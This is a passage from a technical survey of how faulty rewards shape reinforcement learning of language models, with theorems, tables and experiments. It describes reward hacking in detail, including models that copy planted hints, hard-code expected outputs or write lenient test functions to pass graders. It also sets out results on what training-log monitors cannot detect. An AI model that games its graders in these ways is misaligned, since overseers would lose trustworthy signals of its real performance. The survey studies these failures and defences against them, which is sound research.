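The threshold is one half when $m=0$, as in the tabular case, and one quarter when $m=-0.5$. When $m=-1.5$, it is below zero, so accepted errors become more likely relative to correct answers, however rare the errors are.

The second feature, which might measure how confident an answer sounds, separates accepted errors from correct answers. If rejected answers sound as cautious as correct ones, moving the policy away from rejected answers makes its answers sound more confident, which favours the accepted errors.

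With exact gradients, a starting acceptance of two thirds and $m=-0.5$, the result depended on $q$, the starting share of accepted errors. Success rose throughout at $q=0.1$, rose and then fell at 0.3, and fell from the start at 0.5. The team then kept $q$ at 0.3 and changed only the rejected answers, by varying $m$. With $m=-1.5$, success fell after a brief rise, and with $m=0.5$ it did not fall in the period they plotted. The rejected answers can therefore determine whether training lowers success, even though they never earn a reward.

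When a small neural network that learned its own features replaced the fixed features, the three starting shares gave the same three patterns. A share of 0.3 is well below the tabular threshold of one half, so that threshold is not a safe limit for a network. No fixed threshold replaces it, because the group gradients change as the network learns.

### Why J misleads

Rad and colleagues' result on end points doesn't cover a grader that accepts only particular wrong answers, because that grader's false-positive rate depends on which wrong answers the policy gives.

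In the earlier three-answer example, the wrong answer has probability 0.70, the correct answer 0.25 and the exploit 0.05. A pass/fail grader that accepts both the correct answer and the exploit has a false-positive rate of 0.05/0.75, or 6.7%, since wrong answers, including the exploit, total 0.75. $J$ is then 0.93. The table shows what happens under the natural gradient.

| $t$ | Plain wrong | Correct | Exploit | False-positive rate | $J$ |
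|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 25% | 5% | 6.7% | 0.93 |
| 2 | 24% | 63% | 13% | 35% | 0.65 |
| 4 | 4% | 80% | 16% | 80% | 0.20 |
| 8 | under 0.1% | 83% | 17% | 99.5% | 0.005 |

The grader never changes, but its false-positive rate approaches 100% as the exploit replaces the other wrong answers. Success stops at 83%, whereas it would have approached 100% if $J$ had stayed at 0.93.

Under the vanilla gradient, success can fall while $J$ is positive. With the correct answer at 16%, the exploit at 64% and the plain wrong answer at 20%, $J$ is 0.24, but success falls at a rate of 0.0037. A developer who measured $J$ on the untrained model's answers would not expect either result. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty graders, also warns that a grader's error rates change as the policy does. But it treats this as a hypothesis for graders that compare answers with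 a reference solution, because the main evidence comes from a different kind of grader outside reinforcement learning.

### Why the training record can't settle which answers are wrong

Suppose a grader accepts two answers, A and B, but only one is correct. The grader gives the same rewards whichever one it is, so with the same random numbers, the policy samples the same answers and receives the same updates, and the training log is the same. An algorithm that reads only this log must reach the same verdict about which answer is correct, so it is wrong in one of the two cases. Recording more data doesn't help, because the extra data are also identical.

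Moya and colleagues derive three results from this. First, no monitor can tell from the training record alone whether the grader accepted any wrong answers. Second, even if a monitor is given the fact that some accepted answers are wrong, its judgment of any particular accepted answer will be wrong at least half the time under some possible set of correct labels. Third, no rule for adjusting the updates can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also risking fewer correct answers, because swapping the labels turns a reduction in accepted errors into a reduction in correct answers.

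These results rule out guarantees that hold whatever the correct labels are, but monitors can still be useful. For example, someone who can read code may recognize a program that prints the expected outputs without calculating anything. The argument doesn't apply there because that person's knowledge of the task excludes some of the possible labels. In practice, it applies to methods that use only rewards, probabilities and gradients, such as an alarm for unusually fast growth in reward, since correct answers can produce the same growth.

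### Correcting the update with audits

An audit reveals whether an accepted answer is correct. Let $p$ be the probability that the grader accepts an answer, and $p_E$ the probability that it accepts a wrong one. The obvious correction is to subtract $\lambda\nabla p_E$ from the update, where $\lambda$ sets the correction's strength. If every accepted answer is audited and $\lambda=1$, the update becomes $\nabla p-\nabla p_E$, the gradient of the success rate, which is equivalent to training on the true reward.

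A stronger correction can reduce acceptance and, with shared parameters, suppress correct answers too. Moya and colleagues therefore remove the part of the correction that points along the grader's gradient. The remaining part doesn't affect the current growth of $p$, so any probability it removes from accepted errors must go to correct answers.

For the policy with 16% correct answers, 64% exploits and 20% plain wrong answers, the changes to the three logits are as follows.

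| Part of the update | Correct | Exploit | Plain wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader's gradient | +0.032 | +0.128 | −0.160 |
| Raw correction, per unit of $\lambda$ | +0.102 | −0.230 | +0.128 |
| Projected correction, per unit of $\lambda$ | +0.137 | −0.091 | −0.046 |

The raw correction pushes up the plain wrong answer, but the projected correction pushes it down. Adding the projected correction to the grader's gradient makes success rise when $\lambda$ is above about 0.13. The exploit becomes less likely only when $\lambda$ is above about 1.6.

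Their Theorem 5.1 also limits the share of accepted errors over a stretch of training. Suppose audits cover all accepted errors, $D$ is an upper limit on the grader's upward push on $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, and the squared length of the projected gradient of $p_E$ is always at least $\kappa p_E$. Then

$$q(t)\le e^{-\lambda\kappa t}q(0)+\frac{D}{4\lambda\kappa}\big(1-e^{-\lambda\kappa t}\big).$$

The starting share matters less over time, and a stronger correction lowers the limit on the share that remains. The guarantee holds only while the correction keeps its strength, and a developer can't know in advance whether it will.

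Auditing every accepted answer may be impractical. If each one has a 25% chance of being audited, counting each detected error four times gives the right correction on average. This estimate is noisier than one from a full audit, and it works only if every accepted answer could be chosen for an audit.

### The language-model experiment

Moya and colleagues tested the correction on Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model. Each prompt gave six digits and a rule for replacing each one with a pair of digits, so the correct answer had twelve digits. The grader checked only the last two digits. The prompt also contained a hint whose last two digits were right but which had at least one mistake before them, so the grader would accept the wrong answer if the model copied the hint.

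Before reinforcement learning, the team fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and answers the grader would reject. They then ran 20 rounds of GRPO without a KL penalty, sampling eight answers to each of two prompts per round. The table gives test results for one of the two starting mixtures, averaged over five runs per method.

| Training | Accepted | Correct | Accepted errors |
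|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| GRPO, raw correction, all accepted answers audited | 99.7% | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| GRPO, projected correction, all accepted answers audited | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| GRPO, raw correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 96.1% | 3.4% |
| GRPO, projected correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |

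From the other starting mixture, GRPO lowered success from 31.2% to 0.5%. In both cases, accepted errors already outnumbered correct answers before reinforcement learning began, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when accepted errors are fewer than correct answers. The researchers had also taught the model the exploit beforehand.

The projection sped up learning but did not improve the final result. On a separate set of prompts, success after five rounds was 85.0% with the projected correction and 65.6% with the raw one. Auditing only a quarter of accepted answers reduced the number of audits per run from 293 to 72, and the projected correction still achieved about 97% of the gain it had achieved with full auditing. The result with partial auditing is more useful, because a developer who can audit every accepted answer, with a grader that never rejects a correct one, already knows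 the true reward of every sample and could train on it directly. Moya and colleagues did not compare their method with training on the true reward.

### A test suite with real gaps

The accepted errors in that experiment came from a deliberately weak grader. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, instead studied errors that the widely used MBPP test suite accepts. MBPP is the set of Python problems that Plesner and colleagues used, and it has about three tests per problem. An extended version, MBPP+, adds about 105 more per problem. Zhang trained two sets of models on the same 250 problems with the same random seeds, rewarding one set for passing the original tests and the other for passing the extra ones.

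Zhang preregistered the main comparison. The first model was Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, trained in five runs of 400 GRPO steps for each reward. On held-out problems scored with the extra tests, the models trained on those tests were only 0.20 percentage points ahead of the others. The upper 95% bound on the gap was 0.75 points, half the margin Zhang had set in advance.

Accepted errors did not become more common either. Programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones made up 14.5% of rewarded answers in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. That share was also flat in a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters and fell slightly in a DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion. New 800-step runs of both models showed no growth, although the Llama runs could easily have missed a rise of about four percentage points.

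The share of rewarded answers that were wrong varied widely between problems. Before training, Zhang drew 16 answers per problem from each model and checked how many of those that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. For the Qwen model, the check found such answers on 77 training problems. On those problems, 45.9% of the answers rewarded during training were wrong, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. Across problems, the rank correlation between the early check and the later errors was 0.80. A developer could therefore find most of the weak test suites before training.

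Failing an extra test doesn't prove that a program is wrong, because the extra tests contain mistakes too. Zhang classified all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests in the Qwen runs and confirmed real bugs in 47.6% of them (uncertainty interval 36.4% to 60.5%). The figures for DeepSeek and Llama were 45.4% and 62.8%. The analysis was exploratory, and the Qwen figure was 68.8% before Zhang tightened the rules for what counted as a bug.

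There is only weak evidence that these rewards hurt performance on similar problems. On held-out problems with leaky tests, the Qwen models trained on the original tests ended 1.6 points behind, but the DeepSeek models trained on those tests ended 1.4 points ahead.

Zhang concludes that training mostly rewarded bugs the models already produced and did not teach them new ones. Before training, the models usually gave the same wrong outputs on the problems with the most persistent errors. The rewards could still have reinforced these bugs, because in 12% to 14% of the groups where at least one program passed the original tests, every passing program was wrong.

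Zhang relates the lack of growth to Rad and colleagues' theory, since the original tests have a positive $J$. But repeated errors can grow even when $J$ is positive, and the spread of the errors is a better explanation. Accepted errors made up about 15% of rewarded answers and were scattered over many programs. On the problem with the most confirmed bugs, all 55 buggy programs were different. A tabular policy would reinforce each one only slightly. A language model can still learn what such programs have in common, so the tabular rule makes the result plausible but doesn't prove the cause. Training also raised the Qwen models' held-out scores by less than three points, so it may have been too weak to amplify any behavior much.

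### When an exploit takes over

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied exploits that spread much further. They ran GRPO 325 times on LeetCode problems, using Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. In most runs, the model could earn full reward by writing its own test function, which the grader would then run. In the others, it could do so by passing only the examples shown in the prompt. A correct solution earned the same reward as an exploit, as in Moya and colleagues' model.

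They defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers were hacks. The rate of hacking before training did not alone determine the onset. Some models with a higher initial rate took longer to reach it, and runs with the same settings reached it at quite different times. The order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of answers per problem also affected the timing.

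A model can learn from an exploit only after sampling it. Gradient flow includes every possible answer from the start, but real training uses only the answers sampled at each step. Suppose an exploit has a probability of 1 in 10,000. With 256 answers per step, it appears about once every 39 steps, and with 1,024 answers, about once every 10. Deng and colleagues found that sampling more answers per problem could make exploitation start earlier.

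A second reason is that exploits spread between problems. In the runs with visible examples, rewarded wrong answers were more often ordinary faulty programs than programs with the example outputs hard-coded. The hard-coded programs still eventually dominated, although the tabular rule would favour the more common answers. A faulty algorithm that happens to pass one problem's examples is useless on the next, but hard-coding the expected outputs works on every problem, so each success can reinforce it on all of them.

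To predict the onset, Deng and colleagues built a simulator that tracks the probabilities of correct, hacking and other answers for each problem, and learns from a few real runs how a reward on one problem changes behaviour on others. After fitting it to ten runs of the smaller model, they used it to predict the median onset in eight training set-ups for the larger model. The predictions were off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for estimates from five real runs of each set-up. One set-up added no error to either figure, probably because none of its runs reached the threshold. They also used the simulator to choose four problem orders, which in real training delayed the onset by 96.6% on average compared with four standard orders.

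The onset of hacking can differ from the point at which success starts to fall. When the exploit was a self-written test function, Deng and colleagues counted even a correct solution as a hack if its test function was too lenient. Half of the answers could therefore be hacks while many of them still solved the problem.

The review *Checking the Checkers* concludes that a grading error's effect depends less on how often it occurs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce it. This fits the differences between the three studies. Moya and colleagues' model had already learned to copy hints, and copying worked on every prompt. Both of Deng and colleagues' loopholes also worked on every problem, but the model had to find them. The errors Zhang's grader accepted were mostly bugs specific to one problem. A missing KL penalty can't explain the contrast, since neither Zhang nor Moya and colleagues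 used one.

The grader also has to accept the error reliably. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) reports runs in which the grader passed wrong answers that contained the trigger word "python". When it always passed them, training collapsed. At 80%, training was much slower but did not fully collapse, and one Qwen model headed for collapse before starting to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, the models no longer exploited the trigger and learned almost as well as with a perfect grader. An exploit that always passes earns as much as a correct answer, but one that passes half the time earns half as much on average, so training favours the correct answer.

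## Reward errors that slow, spare or speed up learning

A wrong score can change where training ends or how long it takes to get there, or it can have no effect on either. Shang and colleagues classify reward errors by how they affect the growth of average true reward. They study gradient flow on a single prompt, which excludes sampling noise and interference between prompts. Each answer's logit is a weighted sum of fixed features. Their main theorem, on stalling, assumes these features have unit length and are orthogonal, so the tabular rule $dz_a/dt=\pi(a)A_P(a)$ applies. The worked examples below make the same assumption until the part on similar answers.

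| Error | Effect on average true reward |
|---|---|
| Wrong score that is still below the starting average | Usually none |
| Wrong score for an answer the policy almost never gives | Negligible, for a limited time |
| Low score for a middling answer that is likelier than the best one | Can speed up its growth |
| Middling score for a bad answer that is likelier than the best one | Can slow its growth |
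| Higher score for a bad answer than for the best one | Can end in reward hacking |

### Errors that make little difference

Under gradient flow, the average score $V_P$ never falls, so an answer that scores below average at the start stays below average. Suppose the average is 0.4 and a reward model gives a worthless answer 0.3 instead of 0. The answer's logit still falls, but more slowly than it would with the correct score. An error that puts the best answer below average is more harmful, because training then lowers the logit of the answer it should find.

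Errors on improbable answers matter little because the vanilla gradient multiplies each answer's advantage by its probability. Shang and colleagues compare a policy trained on the proxy with one trained on the true reward, where the two rewards differ only on a set of answers $Z$. Their Proposition 2 states that the probabilities the two policies give to any set of answers differ by at most $\epsilon$ up to time $T$, provided that

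$$\pi_0(Z)\le\frac{2\epsilon}{\Delta\,e^{10B^2T}},$$

where $\pi_0(Z)$ is the starting probability of the set, $\Delta$ the largest error in its scores and $B$ the length of the longest feature vector. With $\Delta=B=1$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, the set's starting probability must be below about 9 in 10 million for $T=1$, and below 4 in 100 billion for $T=2$.

No such guarantee could last forever, since a rare exploit with the highest proxy reward eventually takes over. But the bound on when this happens is very conservative. Suppose the policy almost always gives a correct answer that scores 0.8, and gives an exploit that scores 1 once in a million answers. The exploit's probability $x$ then grows at rate $0.4x^2(1-x)^2$ and takes about 2.5 million units of time to reach one half. Under the natural gradient, which lacks the extra factor of $\pi(a)$, it gets there in about 69 units. Errors on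 rare answers are therefore much less benign for an algorithm that resembles the natural gradient.

### Stalling at a middling answer

The same factor can hold back the best answer. In an experiment with exact gradients, Shang and colleagues gave the best answer a reward of 1, a middling answer 0.8 and three bad answers −1 each. The middling answer started with a probability of 50% and the best one with 5%, 10% or 15%, and the bad answers split the rest equally.

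If the best answer starts at 5%, the average reward is 0, so each answer's advantage equals its reward. The best answer's logit rises at 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 and the middling answer's at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Although the best answer has the largest advantage, its probability falls because the middling answer's logit rises eight times as fast. As the bad answers disappear, the average reward approaches 0.8 and the middling answer's advantage approaches 0. The best answer starts to recover only then, when it is so rare that its logit barely moves.

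Training is much faster if the reward for the middling answer is wrongly set to −1. The average reward then starts at −0.9, so the middling answer's advantage is negative and the best answer gains probability from the first step. Solving the equations numerically gives these approximate times.

| Best answer at the start | Its lowest probability, middling answer scored 0.8 | Time to reach 50%, middling answer scored 0.8 | Time to reach 50%, middling answer scored −1 |
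|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.02% | 34,000 | 10 |
| 15% | 6% | 140 | 3 |

More generally, Theorem 1 of Shang and colleagues shows that the accurate reward can delay learning for arbitrarily long if the best answer starts out rare enough. In their proof, the best answer keeps losing probability while the middling answer gains it, until the middling answer's probability is within about $\pi_0(y_\star)^{14/13}$ of 1, where $\pi_0(y_\star)$ is the best answer's starting probability. The gradient is then almost zero, so the policy needs time at least on the order of $\pi_0(y_\star)^{-14/13}$ to move away from the middling answer. If the middling answer instead gets the lowest score, the best answer takes over within a time on the order of $\pi_0(y_\star)^{-1}$.

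Those two exponents are so close that the ratio between the bounds grows tenfold only when the best answer becomes ten trillion times rarer. The theorem therefore proves far less of a delay than the table shows. With rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, it also applies only if the best answer's initial probability is below about one in a million and the bad answers' total probability is between 4% and 8%. Training in the experiment starts well outside these conditions and still stalls, as it does in similar runs with sampled REINFORCE updates.

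The natural gradient stalls much less. From the 5% start, the best answer reaches 50% after 11.5 units of time with the accurate reward, and after 1.5 when the middling answer is scored −1. But Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that an exact natural gradient is impractical for language models, because it requires inverting a matrix with one row and column per parameter.

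With an accurate reward, the stall is only a period of slow learning. Average true reward rises throughout, although someone looking at a plot might mistake the plateau near 0.8 for the end of training.

### When the middling score is the mistake

Suppose the scores are still 1, 0.8 and −1, but the answer that scores 0.8 really deserves −1. The policy follows the same path as before, because training uses the same scores. From the 5% start, average true reward falls from −0.90 to almost −1 while $V_P$ climbs towards 0.8. True reward recovers only once the probability of the best answer does.

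Shang and colleagues classify this error as one that slows learning, and they reserve "reward hacking" for cases where a bad answer outscores the best one. Their distinction depends on where training ends, and here the policy eventually settles on the best answer because it has the highest proxy reward. The early part of training is still reward hacking under the definition used for the earlier cases, because $V_P$ rises while $V_T$ falls. The distinction matters little to a developer whose budget runs out before $V_T$ recovers.

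When a bad answer outscores the best one, stalling can be useful. In the three-answer example, the correct answer scores 0.8, which is below the exploit's score of 1 but above the third answer's score. From the same starting probabilities, the vanilla gradient raises success to about 95% near $t=80$, and success is still above 50% at $t=180$. The natural gradient raises it to only 64%. Success eventually falls to zero with both methods, but the vanilla policy first stalls near the correct answer.

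### Similar answers

Stalling also depends on how much the best and middling answers have in common. Shang and colleagues repeated the 5% experiment with a longer feature vector for the best answer and three degrees of overlap. The best answer's logit initially changes at the following rates.

| Overlap between best and middling answers | From the best answer's own reward | From the middling answer's reward | Total |
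|---|---|---|---|
| Negative (−1.06) | +0.11 | −0.42 | −0.31 |
| None | +0.11 | 0 | +0.11 |
| Positive (+1.06) | +0.11 | +0.42 | +0.54 |

With negative overlap, the policy stalled for longer because rewarding the middling answer pushes the best one down. Shang and colleagues prove that in some such cases the policy never reaches the best answer, even though some parameter values would make that answer almost certain. With positive overlap, the stall was mild because rewarding the middling answer also pushes the best one up.

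If the overlap is large enough, giving the middling answer a low score becomes harmful instead of helpful, because it also lowers the probability of the best answer and can keep the policy from ever reaching it. For example, an almost complete proof may share most of its steps with a complete one, and punishing it could make those steps less likely. The scores and starting probabilities alone therefore don't determine whether a low score for a middling answer helps or harms.

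### Counting only the harmful mistakes

Developers usually rate a reward model by its ranking accuracy, the share of test examples in which it scores the preferred answer above all the rejected ones. This counts every wrong ranking equally. Shang and colleagues propose a harm-aware version that forgives a wrong ranking if all the rejected answers score below the policy's average:

$$\mathrm{HAcc}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{(x,a^+,a^-_1,\dots,a^-_K)\in\mathcal S}\mathbf 1\Big[\max_k r_P(x,a_k^-)<\max\big\{r_P(x,a^+),\,\bar V_P(x)\big\}\Big].$$

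Here $\mathcal S$ is the set of test examples, $x$ is a prompt, $a^+$ is the preferred answer, the $a_k^-$ are the rejected ones, and $\bar V_P(x)$ is the average proxy reward of ten answers sampled from the language model before training. Suppose the preferred answer scores 0.2, the rejected one 0.3 and the model's own answers 0.5 on average. Ordinary accuracy counts this as a mistake, but HAcc doesn't, because training will discourage the rejected answer anyway. HAcc doesn't account for the fact that training will discourage the preferred answer too.

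HAcc was tested by training each of four language models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, on 13 reward models, using RLOO and a small KL penalty. A separate reward model, ArmoRM, stood in for the true reward. HAcc usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its rank correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving less weight to examples with improbable answers did not consistently help. Accuracy on RewardBench2, a public benchmark, predicted the gain much less well than accuracy on the training prompts.

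The reward model internlm2-1_8b-reward shows how much both measures miss. It ranked 82.8% of the training examples correctly, which put it in the middle of the 13 reward models.

| Language model | HAcc of this reward model | Change in true reward | Range for the other 12 reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.892 | +0.220 | +0.238 to +0.374 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.850 | −1.945 | +0.348 to +0.457 |
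| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | 0.854 | +0.281 | +0.212 to +0.275 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.832 | −0.969 | +2.011 to +2.257 |

The same reward model was the best choice for OLMo and made two other models much worse. A GPT judge preferred the trained Llama 1B model to its untrained version in only 0.9% of comparisons. Slow learning can't explain losses like these. HAcc didn't predict the Llama 1B result either, since this reward model had a higher HAcc than several that worked well. For the Qwen model, the correction that HAcc makes to ordinary accuracy was close to zero for all 13 reward models.

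### Partial credit

The stalling result suggests that when a task has two requirements, giving half the reward for meeting only one is risky if the model already meets one far more often than both. Shang and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on 4,000 prompts, each with the same two formatting instructions added (such as starting the response with a verb). One version of the reward gave 0.5 for each instruction followed. The other gave 1 for following both and 0 otherwise.

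When one instruction started out much easier than the other, the model trained with partial credit could learn the easy one and then stop improving, while with the all-or-nothing reward it could learn both. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OLMo-2-1B-Instruct gave similar results.

However, in the setting where the all-or-nothing reward beat partial credit, it succeeded in only about half of the runs. In the others, the model learned neither instruction. Without partial credit, training has nothing to reinforce until the model happens to follow both instructions in the same answer. Each batch contained 1,536 answers, so if one answer in 10,000 follows both, only about 14% of batches would contain such an answer.

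For other pairs of instructions, partial credit worked better. The model learned both instructions quickly, even though one had started out much easier. The all-or-nothing reward sometimes failed completely, especially when the model almost never followed both instructions at the start. The reason may be that what the model learns about following one instruction also helps it follow both, so rewarding answers that follow only one can make answers that follow both more likely. Shang and colleagues did not measure this overlap. They also mention a possible compromise from Sun and colleagues, whose *RL Grokking Recipe* starts with partial credit and later switches to all-or-nothing rewards. For models that almost never succeed at first, this worked better than all-or-nothing rewards from the start.

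Partial credit does harm here mostly by slowing or stopping progress. The half-correct answers stay half correct, and the results contain no evidence that the trained models became worse at the full task.

### Accurate reward models with small differences

A reward model can also slow training without making a single ranking mistake. Razin and colleagues examine the variance of the proxy reward over the policy's own answers,

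$$\mathrm{Var}_\pi(r_P)=\sum_a\pi(a)A_P(a)^2.$$

In the tabular case, $V_P$ rises at rate $\sum_a\pi(a)^2A_P(a)^2$, which can't exceed the variance because every probability is at most 1. A reward model that ranks all answers correctly can therefore still produce almost no gradient if it gives nearly the same score to all the likely ones.

For general language-model policies, Razin and colleagues show that when reward variance is low, the gradient starts small and can't grow quickly, because the higher derivatives are small as well. The time needed to raise average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. By this bound, a thousandfold drop in variance makes the minimum time ten times as long. The bound holds for the true reward as well as the proxy.

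Two further theorems apply to tabular policies. The first is that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly can be fast if it scores one good answer much higher than everything else. The second is that which of two reward models works better can depend on the starting policy. If one gives a high score only to good answer A and the other only to good answer B, a policy that almost never produces B learns quickly from the first and hardly at all from the second. For best-of-$n$ selection, by contrast, only the ranking of answers matters, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

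In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B with RLOO, again with ArmoRM as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the language model's own answers and answers from an existing dataset. They made a sixth by compressing the true reward, which kept every ranking but brought the answers' scores closer together. All the rewards were on a common scale.

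| Reward used in training | Variance | Accuracy on the model's own answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted only to the model's own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Fitted only to the dataset's answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed reward raised true reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on a proxy raised true reward more than training on the true reward did. Across the six reward models, the gain in true reward after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94. These figures are at most a rough guide because they come from only six reward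 models, especially since the researchers built one of them to be accurate and slow.

High variance only makes training raise the proxy reward faster, whether or not the true reward rises too. With longer training, the runs on proxies levelled off sooner than the run on the true reward, and true reward could decline. In a second experiment, which used public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every language model and produced the largest rise in proxy reward, but its low accuracy kept true reward from rising as much.

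Shang and colleagues point out that starting variance doesn't explain the stall at a middling answer. In the 5% example, the accurate reward has a starting variance of 0.82, compared with 0.19 for the reward that gives the middling answer −1, but learning is far slower with the accurate reward. The accurate reward's variance collapses later, once nearly all the policy's answers are the middling one, so a developer who checked variance only before training would pick the slower reward.

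### Losing the best answer while reward rises

In the stalling theorem, the best answer has to start out very rare. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, show that a good starting policy is no protection. They measure a policy by its response coverage, the expected number of samples needed to get a best answer. For a single prompt, this is

$$\mathcal C_\pi=\frac{1}{\pi(\text{best answers})},$$

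so a lower number is better. Their Theorem 2.1 constructs a bandit with one prompt and a tabular softmax policy whose starting coverage is at most 6, meaning that at least one answer in six is already a best one. The reward is accurate and the gradients are exact. To get permanently within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum reward, REINFORCE must first pass through a policy whose coverage is exponentially large in $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$. The number of steps is at least proportional to that coverage divided by $\sqrt\varepsilon$ and the learning rate.

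Huang and colleagues call this coverage collapse. Average reward rises at every step, while the best answers go from common to very rare. Best-of-$n$ selection from the untrained policy would need about six samples on average to find a best answer. Since the reward is accurate, the only problem here is slow learning, but a success rate that counted only the best answers would fall as it does in reward hacking.

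A KL penalty towards the starting policy does not prevent the collapse. The policy can get within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum only if the penalty's coefficient $\beta$ is about as small as $\varepsilon$. With such a small coefficient, the penalty pulls a best answer back strongly only after the answer has become exponentially rare. For example, if $\beta$ is 0.01 and the answer's probability has dropped from one in six to one in a million, the penalty adds only 0.12 to the answer's score, and the vanilla gradient multiplies the answer's advantage by one in a million.

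Their remedy is to replace the reference policy with the current one at regular intervals. The penalty can then be strong, because each round needs only a small improvement. If every round reached its exact optimum, the policy after $k$ rounds would be at $t=k/\beta$ on the natural-gradient path. Along that path, the best answers never lose probability, and the shortfall in reward is at most $\beta\ln(\mathcal C_{\pi_0})/k$. With a starting coverage of 6 and $\beta=1$, 180 rounds bring the shortfall below 0.01. Huang and colleagues prove that approximate rounds keep this rate if each is accurate enough. For policies with fixed features and a reward that is linear in those features, they show that a version of PPO with resets needs a number of steps that grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^3$ instead of exponentially.

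These guarantees assume that the reward is correct. If training uses a proxy, the "best" answers are those with the highest proxy reward, and the resets preserve them even if they are bad. In the three-answer example, exact rounds would follow the natural gradient, so the policy would not have the long plateau near the correct answer that it has under the vanilla gradient.

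## Learned reward models and a stronger reference judge

In most of the examples so far, the true reward was either invented or checkable by a program. The quality of a summary or a piece of advice depends on people's judgement, and asking people at every training step costs too much. Researchers therefore often use a second, stronger model in place of the true reward, as with ArmoRM in the previous section. This gold model scores the policy's answers, while training uses only the proxy.

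Lambert's textbook chapter *Over Optimization* describes an early check of this kind by Bai and colleagues (2022). They split a set of human preferences in half, fitted a reward model to each half, and trained a policy against one of the two. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains in the policy's score from that model no longer raised its score from the other. Since both models learned from the same kind of data, the check could detect only the mistakes they did not share.

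### The 2022 experiment

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a model instead of people to provide all the preference labels. This gold model was a 6-billion-parameter reward model built for InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3. They collected 100,000 pairs of answers, always marked the answer with the higher gold score as preferred, and held back a tenth of the pairs for testing. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest.

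The policy was usually a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, already trained on human demonstrations. Gao and colleagues optimized it against each proxy, either with PPO or by best-of-$n$ selection. They shifted all the scores so that the initial policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1.

As optimization continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues plotted both scores against the KL divergence from the initial policy. For best-of-$n$ selection, they calculated this divergence with the formula $\log n-(n-1)/n$, which gives about 5.9 for $n=1{,}000$. For comparison, the success rate in the three-answer example peaks under the natural gradient at a KL divergence of 0.94, and a policy that always gives the exploit has a divergence of $-\ln 0.05\approx3.0$.

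With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted these curves to the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ mainly sets the early gain and $\beta$ how strongly the curve bends down. Each method has its own pair of values.

Gao and colleagues chose these formulas by trial, not from a theory. They chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$, where the KL divergence is about 10. The reinforcement-learning formula can't be right for very small $d$, because its slope at zero is infinite.

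### Where the curve peaks

The gold score under reinforcement learning peaks where the derivative of its curve, $\alpha-\beta\log d-\beta$, is zero:

$$d^*=e^{\alpha/\beta-1},\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d^*)=\beta d^*.$$

The gain falls to zero at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta}$, where the KL divergence is $e^2\approx7.4$ times its value at the peak. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d^*=\alpha/(2\beta)$ with a height of $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$ and returns to zero at four times the KL divergence at its peak.

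The table uses invented coefficients to show how much the peak's location depends on $\beta$. With $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.20$, the peak is at $d=e^2$, a KL divergence of about 55. Raising $\beta$ to 0.25 moves the peak to $d=e^{1.4}$, a KL divergence of about 16.

| KL divergence | Gold score, $\beta=0.20$ | Gold score, $\beta=0.25$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 16 | 1.29 | 1.01 (peak) |
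| 55 | 1.48 (peak) | 0.74 |
| 100 | 1.39 | 0.24 |
| 200 | 0.99 | −0.88 |

At a KL divergence of 200, the first policy has lost a third of its best gain, while the second is much worse than it was before training.

Under reinforcement learning, one value of $\alpha$ fitted every reward-model size, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as the reward model grew, so the peak came later and was higher. For best-of-$n$ selection, both coefficients changed smoothly with reward-model size.

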